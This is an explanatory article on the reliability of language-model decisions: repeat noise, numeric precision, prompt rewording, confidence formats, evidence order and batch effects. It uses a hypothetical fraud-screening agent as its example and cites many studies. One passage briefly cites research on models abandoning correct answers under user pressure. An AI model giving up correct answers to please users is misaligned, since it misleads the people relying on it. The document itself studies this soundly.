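| Model | Reasons at length? | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 | Standard deviation of accuracy, FP32 | Standard deviation of answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15% | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60% | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92% | 0 | 119 tokens |
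| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71% | 0 | 211 tokens |

9.15% of 30 problems is a little under three. FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors, removed the variation on this test.

Runs that produce different text can still reach the same answer. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the first model in the table produced diverging text on more than 90% of problems in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. Some of that stability may come from errors that cancel out. But different arguments also tend to reach the same answer in mathematics, because a problem has only one correct result. An estimate of the probability of fraud at a company with poor records has no single correct result for the arguments to reach.

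FP32 cut the share of diverging problems to 2.2%, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and computing in 32, which kept the share below 3.4% with 34% less memory than full FP32. All their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they caution that much larger ones may behave differently. A company that runs its own model could adopt this method, but if the accounting agent's operator buys access from a provider, it gets whatever precision the provider uses.

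### How many verdicts change

Jev writes no text before it answers, and its verdicts are fairly steady. Rao and Callison-Burch gave it 819 pairs of a student's chemistry answer and a grading criterion, and ran the whole set five times on one day. Jev judged whether each answer met the criterion, with a cutoff of 0.5. The verdict changed at least once for 2.9% of the pairs when the question was yes/no, and for 3.3% when it was multiple-choice. All of these pairs had a mean probability within 0.1 of the cutoff. The probabilities changed far more often than the verdicts. Depending on how the question was asked, only 4.2% to 35.8% of pairs had exactly the same probability in all five runs.

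Two single runs disagree less often than five runs do. When five verdicts split four to one, four of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree, and when they split three to two, six do. The 2.9% rate of split verdicts therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 1.2% to 1.7% between two runs. With a cutoff of 0.90, the flip rate would depend on how many estimates were near 0.90.

Rao and Callison-Burch also sent 106 items to Perplexity's Decider, another typed-decision model, again a few minutes after the original run. Every verdict and probability was identical. They did not test the Decider over several days, and Perplexity's documentation mentions occasional differences, but the result shows that a model accessed over the internet need not have repeat noise.

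GPT-5.6 Luna, which writes its verdicts at a fixed temperature of 1, was much less consistent. It judged 82 pairs twice and gave the same verdict on 71. Most of these criteria had three to five levels, so there were more ways for the two verdicts to differ than on a yes/no question. The disagreement rate was 13%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

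Tests that repeat an identical request need to bypass any cache of earlier responses. Otherwise, the tester may get the old answers back and wrongly conclude that the model has no noise. Rao and Callison-Burch bypassed their cache for Luna's second run, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* also used uncached repeat calls.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) provides a broader comparison of recent models. Lee put 294 questions to 14 models, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi, then repeated the run with the same seed and a requested temperature of zero. Of the 4,116 model-question pairs, 221 changed from right to wrong or the reverse between the two runs, a flip rate of 5.37%.

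| Model | Questions that changed score, out of 294 | Flip rate between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32 | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28 | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 27 | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 | 6.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 5.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 15 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 2.4% |
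| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0% |

The changes nearly cancelled out in total accuracy because 115 answers went from right to wrong and 106 went from wrong to right. More than 221 answers probably changed, since switching from one wrong answer to another didn't affect the score.

The table reflects how the requests reached the models as well as how noisy the models are, so I wouldn't read it as a ranking of the models' own noise. Lee sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that can pass them to different companies running the same model. When Rao and Callison-Burch used OpenRouter to query a DeepSeek model, 11 providers answered the requests. Two identical requests may therefore run on different hardware and software. Luna's temperature is also fixed, so Lee's setting of zero may have had no effect.

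The type of task also mattered. Coding questions produced 73 of the 221 changes and mathematics only one, although Lee asked the same number of each. Coding answers may be long enough for more things to go wrong, but the mathematics questions were also at primary-school level, and a model that gets a question right every time produces no changes.

### Questions on which judges disagree

Lee's questions have known answers, while the accounting agent has to weigh evidence that points both ways. An older study, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), comes closer to that situation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals cases in which a judge had dissented. They had a model shorten each case to the facts and the best arguments for either side, with the names changed. They then asked three models which party should win each case, repeating the question 20 times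 per model at temperature zero.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model with a fixed temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. None of these models is current, so the figures don't show what an agent would do today.

These figures are also higher than the flip rate between two runs, because a question counted as unstable even if only one of its 20 answers differed. Two randomly chosen runs disagree 10% of the time on such a question, and 53% of the time on one whose answers split evenly. The flip rate between two runs was therefore between about 1% and 6% for Claude, 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and 5% and 27% for Gemini. The true rates for GPT-4o and Gemini were probably in the lower part of those ranges, because just a few answers differed on many of their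 questions.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. Dozens of unlogged maintenance visits could likewise point to fraud or to careless technicians. A reviewer who read only one of the agent's explanations might find it convincing without knowing that the agent would reach the opposite conclusion on the next run.

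The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. A company that is a clear case for one model may therefore be borderline for another, so a tester has to find the borderline cases separately for each model.

### Why 96% reliability still allows flips

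In the survey study by Graham and colleagues, repeated calls accounted for only about 4% of the variance in GPT-5.4's optimism ratings. But that percentage compares the noise with the spread across all cases, while whether a particular decision flips depends on how close that case is to the cutoff.

The average of the three calls for each response had a standard deviation of 16.19 points across the sample, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 4% of the variance of a single call is noise, the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and two calls on the same response differ by 3.7 points on average. If these scores were probabilities, two runs on a company with a mean of 88% would fall on opposite sides of a 90% cutoff 40% of the time, almost as often as with a σ of 0.04. Graham and colleagues had web search switched on, so part of this noise may come from calls that found different pages.

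Reliability also falls when the cases are more alike, even if the noise doesn't change. Forecasts for executives answering the survey for the first time were close together, with a standard deviation of roughly four points within a quarter. If the noise was 3.3 points for them too, the correlation between two calls would be below 0.6 in that group. An accounting agent could have the same problem if a simple filter first removes every company with clean books, because the estimates for the remaining, suspicious companies are closer together. A correlation measured on all companies would then overstate how repeatable the agent's decisions are.

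Among estimates that are actual probabilities, the closest comparison is with Cao and colleagues' forecasting agent, which had an average σ of about 0.04, nearly four times the 0.011 implied by Jev's repeat calls. A larger σ is unsurprising because the agent searched the web and wrote out its reasoning on every run, but the two systems also answered different questions.

### Whether the noise stays the same over time

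The usual way to measure σ is to send the same request several times in quick succession. This works if the mean of the answers stays the same over time. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested that assumption on a fixed version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours, at a temperature of 1, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1.

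The researchers found no long-term drift, but they did find regular cycles. These explained 20.3% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and moved the expected score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. The researchers suspect that providers use cheaper methods, such as compressed versions of a model, when many people are online, but they could not observe OpenAI's servers.

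The cycles explain 20.3% of the variance in ten-answer averages, but they would explain only about 2% of the variance of a single answer, because averaging ten answers removes about nine tenths of their random variance. Chance alone gives each ten-answer average a standard deviation of about 0.08, which makes a swing of 0.139 hard to measure precisely. Tschisgale and Wulff found no peak at exactly 24 hours, which they explain by a daily rhythm that changes over the week. That rhythm should produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours, but the peaks they found were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours, so the explanation fits only loosely. The study tested one model on one physics problem, so it gives a reason to check fraud estimates for cycles but does not prove that they would have them.

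Even a small cycle could matter near a cutoff. If every estimate were 0.02 higher at night, a nightly review would tend to report a company at 0.89 that a daytime review would not. Five repeats on one afternoon would miss this, but a tester can spread them over different hours and days for the same cost.

A change of model is a more ordinary risk. Rao and Callison-Burch sent their requests to "jev-latest", a name that points to the provider's current version. In their repeat test on 19 September 2026, that was version 1.13.0. By late October, *To Jev or Not to Jev* was using version 1.14. An accounting agent set to "jev-latest" could have switched models between two monthly reviews without anyone at the company changing anything, and its operator would then have to measure σ again.

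## Rewording the question

Suppose the operator changes the accounting agent's prompt from "How likely is fraud?" to "What is the probability of fraud?" The estimate for one company falls from 0.91 to 0.88, and the agent no longer reports the company. The new wording may have caused the drop, but the old prompt might also have given 0.88 on a second run, so running each prompt once isn't enough to tell whether the wording made a difference.

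### Separating wording noise from repeat noise

A fair test runs every wording several times. The scatter within one wording is repeat noise. The averages for the different wordings scatter partly because the wordings have different effects and partly because each average comes from only a few runs. Subtracting the part due to the small number of runs leaves

wording variance ≈ variance of the averages − repeat variance / R,

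where R is the number of runs per wording. Suppose repeat noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, each wording gets five runs, and the averages have a standard deviation of 0.042. The wording variance is then about 0.0016, which is a standard deviation of 0.04. With one run per wording, the tester would see a spread of 0.05 and might blame all of it on the wording.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses this design to study right and wrong answers. Four models answered 402 questions from three benchmarks, each in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wordings differed than when the wording was the same. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small open model Qwen-3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer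 in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

We can use that gap to estimate how much rewording changes the model's probability of being right. If that probability is p under one wording and q under another, the disagreement between the wordings exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly (p − q)². A gap of 10.6 percentage points therefore means that p and q differed by about 0.33 (as a root mean square). Most questions probably had a smaller difference and a few a much larger one. For the accounting agent, a difference of that size would mean reporting a company in 31% of runs under one wording and 64% under another. An operator who repeated only one of the two prompts would see only the rate for that prompt and have no reason to suspect that the other gave a different one.

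### Checking that the meaning is the same

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether rewording a dilemma changes a model's choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 dilemmas, such as whether to bring in a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it rains. Two judges checked every rewrite, and the researchers dropped any that either judge rejected, without looking at how the tested models had answered it. They ran the remaining 262 dilemmas four times per model. In four models, they found no reliable change in how often the model put the living subject first. This suggests that the average is stable under rewording, although some dilemmas could have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

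In Riasat's gene-selection study, repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, but two prompts that the study describes as semantically equivalent did not always produce the same list. When the wording changed, ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) kept 17 of its 20 genes, Claude Opus 4.5 kept all 20, and Gemini 3 kept only three.

The full prompts, however, ask for different things. One asks the model to use both the size of the effect and the statistical evidence, while the other tells it to rank primarily by the size of the effect and use the statistical evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst might well return a different list for each, so Gemini's list could have changed because the model followed its instructions. Claude's unchanged list is at least as worrying. On an almost identical version of the first prompt, its list had nothing in common with the statistical reference, and a model that isn't using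 the table properly is unlikely to respond to a new rule for using it. Because the two prompts differ in meaning, the study doesn't measure wording noise.

### The case, the question and the answer format

The accounting agent's prompt contains a description of the case, a question and the required answer format. A tester can reword any of these but should change only one at a time. Reordering the documents or asking for the probability that the company is innocent would test more than the effect of wording.

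Rewording the case can be as simple as replacing "the log has no entry for 30% of the visits" with "the log confirms 70% of the visits". *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this kind of rewording by describing the same odds to seven models as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The two descriptions led to different advice far more often than repeated runs of the same description did. The riskiness of the advice shifted by an average of 0.535 when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, but only 0.109 when it was 80%. A tester who tries a rewording only on weak cases may therefore misjudge its effect on cases near the cutoff.

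In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 opinion questions and had people validate five paraphrases of each. Five models answered "yes", "no" or "neither" under deterministic settings. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the phrasing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with itself but disagreed more often with the other models.

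Opinion questions resemble the fraud case because the answer can't be looked up. But newer models have replaced all five of these, and a yes/no answer hides any shift too small to change it. Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that training and reasoning design matter more than model size, but the five models differ in all of these respects at once, so comparing them can't really separate the effects.

The answer format looks like the most harmless thing to change, and it may have the largest effect.

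### Ten instructions and seven ways to ask for confidence

*Calibration Is Not Enough* measures wording noise in confidence itself, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. The researchers kept each question fixed and changed only the instruction around it, in ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". They used greedy decoding to keep random draws out of the comparison. Their robustness score is

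1 − the average standard deviation of a question's confidence across the wordings,

so a score of 1 means that the confidence never changed.

When only the answering instruction changed, the confidence that models stated in words scored 0.986, an average standard deviation of 0.014. When the researchers instead tried seven versions of the request for confidence, the score fell to 0.913, an average standard deviation of 0.087. This deviation is about six times the first, and about twice the 0.04 in the earlier examples. Five of the versions varied the numerical scale or the word "probability", and the other two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", one as a lettered list.

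Most of the increase probably comes from the verbal phrases. Confidence figures from the numerical versions correlated better with one another than with those from the phrases, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered list. A flaw in the test may also explain part of the increase, since the "certainty" prompt, as printed, asks for a number between 0 and 10, while the paper describes a scale from 0 to 1.

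Even 0.986 is compatible with large swings in individual estimates. An average standard deviation of 0.014 could mean that every estimate moves slightly, or that 97% never move and the other 3% swing between 0 and 1. In one example from the paper, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked which element has an atomic weight of 22, the symbol Ti and a name from Greek mythology. It gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence in that answer was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

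The score also compares only wordings that produced the same answer as the default wording, which were 64% to 88% of the total depending on the dataset. That is the right comparison for studying confidence in a given answer, but an operator would also want to count the changed answers. Stated confidence barely moved when the answer's meaning changed, so some of its robustness comes from models writing much the same number whatever they answer.

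At a cutoff of 0.90, the answer format alone can determine whether the model reports a case. A model that would write 0.85 must choose 8 or 9 if it is limited to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and only 9 leads to a report. With verbal phrases, the software has to convert words into numbers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* assigns 0.80 to "Very Good Chance", 0.90 to "Highly Likely" and 0.95 to "Almost Certain", based on a survey of how people read such phrases. If a developer assigned 0.88 to "Highly Likely" instead, every company with that label would fall below the cutoff.

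A new wording can also leave the agent without an estimate. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that under one paraphrase, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence figure for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment benchmark. Under three other changes to the prompt, it did so for at least 94%. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the readable share considerably. An agent whose software treats a missing number as "below the cutoff" would report almost no companies, and its decisions would look the same as if the companies were honest.

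### Why one study finds agreement and another almost none

Two studies of stated confidence seem to contradict each other. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, revised in August 2026) tests models that can search the web and checks how the request for confidence affects the answer. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other told it to give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 with confidence stated as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".

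| | Kale | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Task | 100 factual questions | 15,000 model-question pairs, factual recall and mathematics |
| What changed | The sentence asking for a number | A number or a label |
| Correlation | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.126 |

Model size, task and format all differ, so no one of them explains the gap. Format is the most likely main cause, because Kale changed a sentence while Ghosh and colleagues changed the scale. The results of *Calibration Is Not Enough* support this, and also suggest that small models handle a new format less well.

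The small Qwen models also stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of the 15,000 cases, or 87%. Because these numbers vary so little, even a sensible set of labels would correlate weakly with them. Using these numbers with a cutoff of 0.90, the models would report almost everyone.

Ghosh and colleagues also let the models choose between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more. Going from stating a number to making a bet is a bigger change than the abstract's description of the templates as "slightly different" suggests, but a developer makes much the same change by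 rewriting "give a probability" as "report only if you are sure enough".

Kale takes the correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 as a sign that the confidence figures are reasonably stable, which is fair for judging calibration over many questions. But with a cutoff, the bell-curve formula implies that 16% to 18% of decisions differ between the two wordings at those correlations if half of all cases pass. If only 5% pass, 40% to 45% of the reports made under one wording would be missing under the other. These figures are rough because stated confidence does not follow a bell curve. Kale reports no repeats of the same wording, so some of the disagreement may be variation that would occur even without rewording.

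### When every estimate moves by 0.03

Decisions can flip even when the estimates under two wordings have a correlation of 1.00, because correlation ignores any shift that all the estimates share. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how unusual the structure of a model's output is, therefore reports both the rank correlation between two wordings and the average difference in score. One model, Mistral Large 4, had a mean score of 5.16 under the original prompt, 5.27 under one rewording and 7.97 under another. The test used only ten outputs per rewording, so chance may explain part of the change.

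Suppose again that a new wording adds 0.03 to every estimate near the cutoff. Under the old wording, 100 of 1,000 companies are at or above 0.90, and just below 0.90 there are ten companies for each 0.01 of probability. Under the new wording, the 30 companies that were between 0.87 and just under 0.90 are also reported, and no company drops out.

The table compares this with random noise that flips the same number of decisions.

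| | Uniform shift of 0.03 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change | 30 | 30 |
| From silence to a report | 30 | About 15 |
| From a report to silence | 0 | About 15 |
| Total reports | 130 | About 100 |
| Correlation between wordings | 1.00 | Below 1.00 |

The flip rate between the two wordings is 3% in both columns, but the operator sends 30% more allegations after the shift. Every earlier report recurs, so a tester who only checks for those reports would find nothing wrong. Counting the flips in each direction would reveal the problem.

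Noise between runs doesn't reduce the shift's overall effect. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the company whose estimate moved from 0.88 to 0.91 now reaches the cutoff in 60% of runs, up from 31%. The chance rises less for other companies, but if the estimates are spread evenly around the cutoff, the increases still add up to about 30 extra reports. Averaging many answers to the new prompt would only measure the shifted estimates more precisely.

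Moving from 0.87 to 0.90 raises the log-odds by 0.30. A new document would have the same effect if it were 1.35 times as likely to exist when there is fraud as when there is none. Such a document would be weak evidence, but here the shift comes from an edit to the prompt, which applies to every company in the file. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that abandon correct answers under pressure from a user. The differences between experimental conditions were only 2.1 times as large, in log-odds, as the differences between paraphrases of the same condition. A tester could make this comparison for the accounting agent by adding a document of known strength to some files and comparing its effect with that of a new wording.

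If the operator freezes the prompt, each of the 30 companies gets the same decision every month, apart from variation between repeated runs. But whether that decision is to report still depends on which of two equivalent sentences the developer happened to write.

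## Reordering the evidence and changing the surrounding text

Freezing the prompt fixes the instructions but not the documents that follow them. The accounting agent reads invoices in the order its search returns them. Next month, the same search may return the same files in a different order, which could change the agent's estimate.

### When order should matter

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which documents are read does not affect the final probability. Each independent document adds its own amount to the log-odds, and the sum is the same in any order. The calculation is harder when documents bear on each other, but the result still depends only on their combined contents. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin of unknown bias as its simplest case. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip, after n heads in t flips,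 is (n + 1) / (t + 2). Seven heads in ten flips give 0.67, whether the heads came first or last.

This formula assumes that the coin never changes. If someone might have swapped it halfway through, a run of heads at the end would be evidence of a swap. Companies do change, so unlogged visits that all began when a new manager arrived are different evidence from the same number spread over ten years. If the invoices are dated, this pattern is visible whatever order they are presented in.

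Order can also convey emphasis. An investigator who assembles a file may put the most important documents first, and a reader who knows this can reasonably give them more weight. But a search engine ranks documents by how well they match the query, which is a poor measure of how strongly they indicate fraud.

The order of evidence can affect a language model's answer because the model processes a prompt from left to right. What it computes for an invoice can draw on earlier text but not on later text. If the delivery log comes first, the model can use it while processing each invoice, but if the log comes last, the model can connect the two only after it has processed the invoices. Training may teach the model to reach the same answer in either order, but its design doesn't guarantee that.

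Splitting the evidence into separate messages can also change the estimate. Samanta and colleagues gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same coin flips, either all in one prompt or one per turn. The smaller models gave visibly different estimates in the two formats, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

### Dates and positions on the page

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses scenarios with conflicting reports, for example about where something was or who had permission to do something. The researchers independently varied which event happened later and which report came first in the prompt, to separate an event's date from its place in the text. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of choices for one of the two answers for seven of the 13 models.

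| Model | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 17.0 | 39.4 |

The opposite signs in the last column mean that position shifted choices in opposite directions for different models. Swapping the reports changed at least 43.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's choices. The true share could be higher because flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. For the same reason, an order effect near zero doesn't prove that a model is stable. GPT-6 Sol followed the event time almost every time, so order could have changed hardly any of its choices. Claude Opus 4.7 followed it much less consistently, so its order effect of −2.3 could include many flips that cancelled out.

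The order effect also changed when Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant structured material to the prompts, falling from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B. Restating the relevant facts in prose reduced it to 6.6 and 3.3 points, respectively. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, however, the same restatement increased the effect by 9.7 points. A developer therefore can't assume that restating the facts will make an agent less sensitive to order, and has to repeat the order test after changing the prompt.

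Most of the models answered almost perfectly once the prompt included a trusted record that settled the question. The order of the reports affected the answers when they conflicted and no such record was present, as in a file of invoices without matching visits.

Models that reason before answering may be less sensitive to order. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models questions with a text passage and a list of database facts that conflicted. Only one of the two sources was right. The gap in the share of exactly correct answers between putting the misleading source first and putting it second averaged 5.1 percentage points for the nine general models and 2.2 for the three reasoning models. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced its gap from 3.7 to 2.6 points when the database was wrong, and from 7.6 to 4.5 when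 the text was wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini had gaps below 0.9 points in both cases, but so did GPT-5.1, which the study counts as a general model.

These gaps are differences between total scores, so changes in opposite directions cancel out too. With 802 questions, o3-mini's smallest gap of 0.24 points is a net change of two correct answers. Zhao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how many decisions flipped to produce it.

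### Reading the evidence one item at a time

An agent that receives documents one at a time can act before it has seen them all, so their order can change its decision even if every estimate is correct. Suppose the accounting agent starts at a probability of fraud of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. An incriminating document is four times as likely with fraud as without it, and an exonerating document is four times as likely without fraud as with it. If the incriminating document arrives first, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or a probability of 0.92, and the agent reports the company before the second document brings the estimate back to 0.75. If the exonerating document arrives first, the estimate falls to 0.43, then returns to 0.75, and the agent never reports the company.

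In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,050 published medical cases, each split into an average of 25.6 observations that were revealed one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or make a final choice among ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the first point at which the evidence singled out the correct diagnosis, on average after about 21 observations. The researchers shuffled only the observations before that point, in up to four ways per case. They counted a change if two runs of the same case gave different diagnoses or if only one gave a diagnosis.

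Shuffling the evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the outcomes, depending on the model. Some of this is repeat noise, but a second test suggests that repeat noise can't explain all of it. Reassigning the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes, including changes from repeat noise, so even the highest rate in this test was below the lowest rate from shuffling.

Many of these runs ended early, when the model had seen different evidence in the two orders. To exclude this cause, Feng and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that both reached the marked point, by which time the model had seen the same evidence in each. They read the model's probabilities for the ten diagnoses from its tokens, using a copy of the conversation so that the measurement couldn't affect the run. The two sets of probabilities were similar on average, but in eight of the nine models,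 6.2% to 20.6% of the final outcomes still differed. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, almost always answered early, which left only seven cases to compare.

| Model | Cases that reached the point in both orders | Average divergence of the probabilities | Final outcomes that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76 | 0.016 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 420 | 0.009 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 635 | 0.044 | 15.4% |
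| Kimi-K2.6 | 807 | 0.017 | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 780 | 0.015 | 20.6% |

The divergence in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 0.69 for probabilities with nothing in common. The averages are small on that scale, but shifts of that size can still move a probability across a fixed cutoff. On a yes/no question, a change from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a divergence of only 0.010, and a change from 0.90 to about 0.66 gives 0.044. Part of the disagreement in outcomes may therefore come from real differences in the probabilities, and part from repeat noise.

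The rest would have to come from the step between the probability and the action. In this experiment the model itself decided when to answer, writing "wait" or "answer" before it named a diagnosis. Of two runs with nearly the same probabilities, one may answer immediately while the other waits, reads more and settles on a different diagnosis or never answers. If the accounting agent decides when to report in the same way, its operator can't reliably tell from a log of its fraud estimates when it will act. The operator can avoid this by having software compare each estimate with the cutoff, and can prevent early reports by also making the software wait until the agent has read the whole file.

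With reasoning switched on, seven of the models still acted too early, answering before the marked point in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had done so in only 24.6% of cases without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' smaller gaps come from prompts that contained all the evidence, so they may not apply to agents that can stop reading early.

Feng and colleagues also tested additions that carried no new information. At the same point in a case, they either repeated an earlier observation or inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. The next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. A duplicate invoice or an e-mail footer could be such an addition in the accounting agent's file.

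The order of the evidence can matter much less when added software keeps a model from acting on its first conclusion. The software tested with five models supplies reference knowledge about similar diseases, asks for a second review of each proposed diagnosis and checks that the evidence cited for it is in the record. It reduced the share of diagnoses that changed after reordering from between 28.5% and 44.5% to between 0.9% and 4.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 44.5% to 2.9%. A version for fraud detection would need its own reference material.

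### Screening many files in one prompt

To save money, a developer might have the agent screen 25 companies in one prompt and return 25 verdicts. Each company's verdict could then depend on the other 24. Xie and Alanwar tested this on 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging whether social-media comments were harmful, grading short science answers and predicting the star ratings of reviews. They ran every item alone and in three different random batches of 25, always taking the most likely token.

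They compared the effect of a new batch with that of trivial changes, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction.

| Task | Models | Decisions that changed in a new batch | Excess over the largest trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and grading | Five with 4 to 9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Harm and grading | Four with 14 to 32 billion parameters | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
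| Star ratings | Five with 4 to 9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

Star ratings were easy for these models, and few reviews were close calls. The larger models did better than the smaller ones, but on average one in ten of their decisions still changed.

In one example, a student wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance, which matches the reference answer. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct with a probability of 0.97 when it graded that answer alone. In two random batches the model marked it only partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third it marked it correct again with 1.00. A decision can therefore change between batches even when its probability was far from any cutoff. Across harm and grading, 6% to 21% of the decisions a model was sure about when it saw the item alone changed between batches, compared with 14%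 to 38% of the unsure ones.

The usual accuracy check would have missed nearly all of this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For the five smaller models, it differed by only −0.033 to +0.010 between batches and single items. Accuracy can stay at 75% while 50 of 100 decisions change, if two batchings each produce 25 errors and no item is wrong in both.

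Batching also changed how often some models flagged comments as harmful. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when given them one at a time and 31% when given them in batches. An accounting agent with a similar shift would send far fewer reports after its developer started batching, even though nothing about the companies had changed.

### Order, position and neighbours

Putting an item in a new random batch changes its position, the order of the other items and which items share the prompt. To separate the effects of these changes, Xie and Alanwar made only some of them at a time. The table shows the results for the Granite model on harmful comments.

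| Change from the original batch | Order of the others | Item's position | Neighbours | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the others around the item | New | Same | Same | 9.8% |
| Shuffle the whole batch | New | New | Same | 13.4% |
| Bring in new neighbours | New | Same | New | 13.3% |
| Form a new random batch | New | New | New | 15.5% |

Shuffling the whole batch keeps the same neighbours but changes everything else, so the difference between a new batch and a full shuffle, 15.5 − 13.4 = 2.1 points, is the neighbours' contribution. In the same way, the item's position contributes 15.5 − 13.3 = 2.2 points. Of the remaining 11.2 points, 9.8 come from the order of the other items and 1.4 from particular combinations of position and neighbours. Subtraction works because the chance of a flip, 2p(1 − p), is twice the variance of a yes/no decision, and variance can be split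 into parts that add up to the total.

The 9.8% is the least exact of these figures, because Xie and Alanwar could measure it at only five positions per batch. One was the first position, where the model writes its verdict before any others and order matters less. After correcting for this, they attribute 62% to 80% of the flips in the five smaller models to order and at most 14% to the neighbours themselves. Voting over different orders of the same batch can't prevent the flips caused by the neighbours.

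The other items in a batch affect a verdict through their texts and through the verdicts the model has already written for them. Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and edited the preceding text. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 8% to 54%. If the accounting agent clears the first ten companies in a prompt, those verdicts may affect its verdict on the eleventh.

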